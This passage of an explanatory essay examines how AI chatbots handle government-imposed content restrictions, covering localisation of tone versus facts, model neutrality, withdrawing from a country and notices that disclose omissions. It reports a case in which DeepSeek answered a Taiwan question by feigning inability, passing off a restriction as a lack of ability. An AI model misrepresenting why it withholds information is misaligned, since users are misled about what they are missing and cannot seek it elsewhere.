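The requirement that a restriction be "necessary" partly addresses this objection, because a government has to explain why a milder one would not work. The Board points to a milder option that social media companies already use, which is to block content only in the country that prohibits it. An AI company could similarly apply a restriction only in the service it offers in that country, rather than train it into a model that everyone uses, so that people elsewhere could still get the information.

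Human-rights law is more useful for deciding whether a chatbot may answer than whether its answer is accurate. For example, a right to receive information about Crimea doesn't determine what a chatbot should say about who owns it.

### Local tone and common facts

OpenAI takes a middle position, allowing localisation to change language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. This resembles Ko's separation of facts from opinions. Users in Riyadh and Oslo may prefer different examples or levels of formality, but an incorrect arrest date would mislead both.

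It can be hard to separate tone from substance. Calling the islands the Falklands or the Malvinas may simply follow the user's language, but it can also imply support for a claim. Words such as "reunification" and "annexation" are more loaded, because each expresses a judgement about the event it describes. Names can also affect a model's answers. When Ko replaced "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" and named the People's Republic in full, every model's answers moved towards Taiwan's position, by 0.10 to 0.33 on a scale from −1 to 1.

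OpenAI could reply that its rule also covers the balance of facts, so it forbids changes of wording that alter this balance. Outsiders could check for such changes by asking two local versions the same question and listing the facts in each answer. If only one version mentioned Orvik's conviction, the versions would differ in substance. Outsiders would still have to decide whether the conviction belonged in a short biography, but that is easy to decide for a court's verdict on why a minister left office.

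### One neutral model or many different ones

The American purchasing order calls for models that are neutral and truth-seeking. Applied worldwide, this principle would give every user the same facts and prevent governments from negotiating exceptions. It rests on the sensible premise that the truth about an event doesn't depend on the reader's country.

Deciding who defines neutrality is difficult. A chatbot could arguably be neutral by giving equal space to Russia's and Ukraine's claims to Crimea, describing only who controls it, or giving more weight to the view that most countries hold. Noels and colleagues point out that there is no universal standard for which facts are relevant, so even a chatbot that makes no errors must choose what to include.

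Developers can still make answers more neutral without a perfect definition of neutrality or agreement on an ideal answer. For example, an answer that attributes each government's claim to that government is more neutral than one that presents a single claim as settled.

Noels and colleagues recommend that governments encourage models from many regions and with many political outlooks, prevent monopolies and avoid strict regulation of AI. Users could then compare several models, and one company's mistakes would be less likely to affect everyone.

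This works only if people can and do use more than one model. Diverse models abroad do little to help users whose government allows only approved chatbots. Noels and colleagues worry that heavy regulation could create "ideological silos", but these could also form if each country mainly used its own model. Different models can also share an error if their developers used the same training text.

The argument for diversity among models is more convincing for opinions than for facts. Someone deciding whether sanctions are justified may benefit from several models that present different views. But if five models give five different dates for Orvik's arrest, at least four are wrong, and the user would be better off with the court record.

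### Leaving a country

A company that objects to a local law can stop offering its chatbot in that country. This avoids taking part in censorship, but it may leave people there with less information.

Google faced this choice with its search engine. In 2006, it launched a censored version in China and told users when it had removed results. Google stopped censoring results in 2010 and redirected users to its Hong Kong site, which China later blocked. Most people in mainland China then had to rely on domestic search engines that followed the censorship rules.

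Whether the company should stay or leave depends partly on what users would have instead. Suppose Karsenian law would make a foreign chatbot decline 10 questions out of 100, each with a notice, while the only local chatbot silently leaves out the answers to 30, including the same 10. If the foreign company left, its users would lose 20 answers and all the notices. But if the law required the foreign chatbot to state that Orvik retired because of poor health, a company that stayed would be spreading a falsehood to users who might trust its name. The company should also consider whether accepting one government's demands would encourage others to make similar ones.

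### What a notice can repair

Disclosure could be a compromise between these positions, because the company would obey the local law and users would know that something was missing. It would also improve on current practice. *Echoes of Power* (2025) asked models whether Taiwan belongs to China. DeepSeek replied, "Sorry, I'm not sure how to approach this type of question yet", and suggested discussing mathematics. This reply presents the restriction as a lack of ability. Another model in the comparison described both sides' positions in one paragraph, so the question was not unusually difficult.

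Social media companies already give notices of this kind. In 2024, after a recommendation from the Oversight Board, Meta began telling users when it had removed their posts because of a government request. This is easier for Meta than for an AI company, because Meta knows which post it removed, while a chatbot that leaves out a conviction may never have produced a sentence about it.

Whether a company can write an accurate notice depends on where the omission comes from:

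- **A service filter.** The filter's software can record which rule it applied, so the company can name the country and the law. The notice doesn't restore the answer, but it tells users what kind of information to look for elsewhere.
- **Deliberate post-training.** The company knows the rule but may not know which answers it affected, and the model's own explanations are unreliable. If the company adapted an existing model, it could put each question to the original version too and add a notice when the answers differ in substance. This would cost more, and it would miss any omission the two versions share.
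- **A gap in the training text.** Neither the company nor the model may know that anything is missing. Comparing answers across languages or scripts can reveal some gaps, but not a fact that censors removed everywhere.

When training text has gaps, a company could at least warn users that a government controls much of the press in their language. But a general warning doesn't identify which answers are incomplete, and it may make users doubt accurate ones too.

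Notices on some answers might also make the others seem more trustworthy. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that when some false headlines carried warnings, people rated false headlines without warnings as slightly more accurate. Chatbot users might assume that an answer without a notice is complete. A company that can detect only filtered answers should therefore say that its notices do not cover omissions that result from training.

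### What readers do about missing information

A notice helps only if people then look elsewhere. In an experiment published in 2019, the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free software for reaching websites that China blocks. Access alone had little effect on how much politically sensitive news the students read. When the researchers also encouraged some students to visit foreign news sites for a while, many continued afterwards, and their knowledge and political beliefs changed.

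People may respond more strongly when they suddenly lose something they use. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found that after China blocked Instagram in 2014, many users got software to bypass the block and then began using other blocked sites. Instagram users had an obvious reason to act, but someone who asks about Orvik and gets a pleasant biography does not.

Research on AI suggests that misleading answers could also change people's beliefs. Chupilkin cites one experiment in which GPT-4 persuaded people in online debates, and another in which interacting with biased AI systems amplified people's biases. Neither experiment tested omissions caused by regional restrictions, and Chupilkin leaves open whether differences in answers across languages change what people believe about the war. Many people could encounter such differences, since 10% of respondents to a 2026 Reuters Institute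 survey had used a chatbot for news in the previous week.

A direct experiment could give people different answers about an unfamiliar politician like Orvik. Some would see a refusal, some an incomplete answer and some a full account, with or without a notice. Researchers could then ask participants why the politician left office, how sure they were, and whether they wanted to read more. Letting them search the web afterwards would show whether those who saw a notice found the missing fact.
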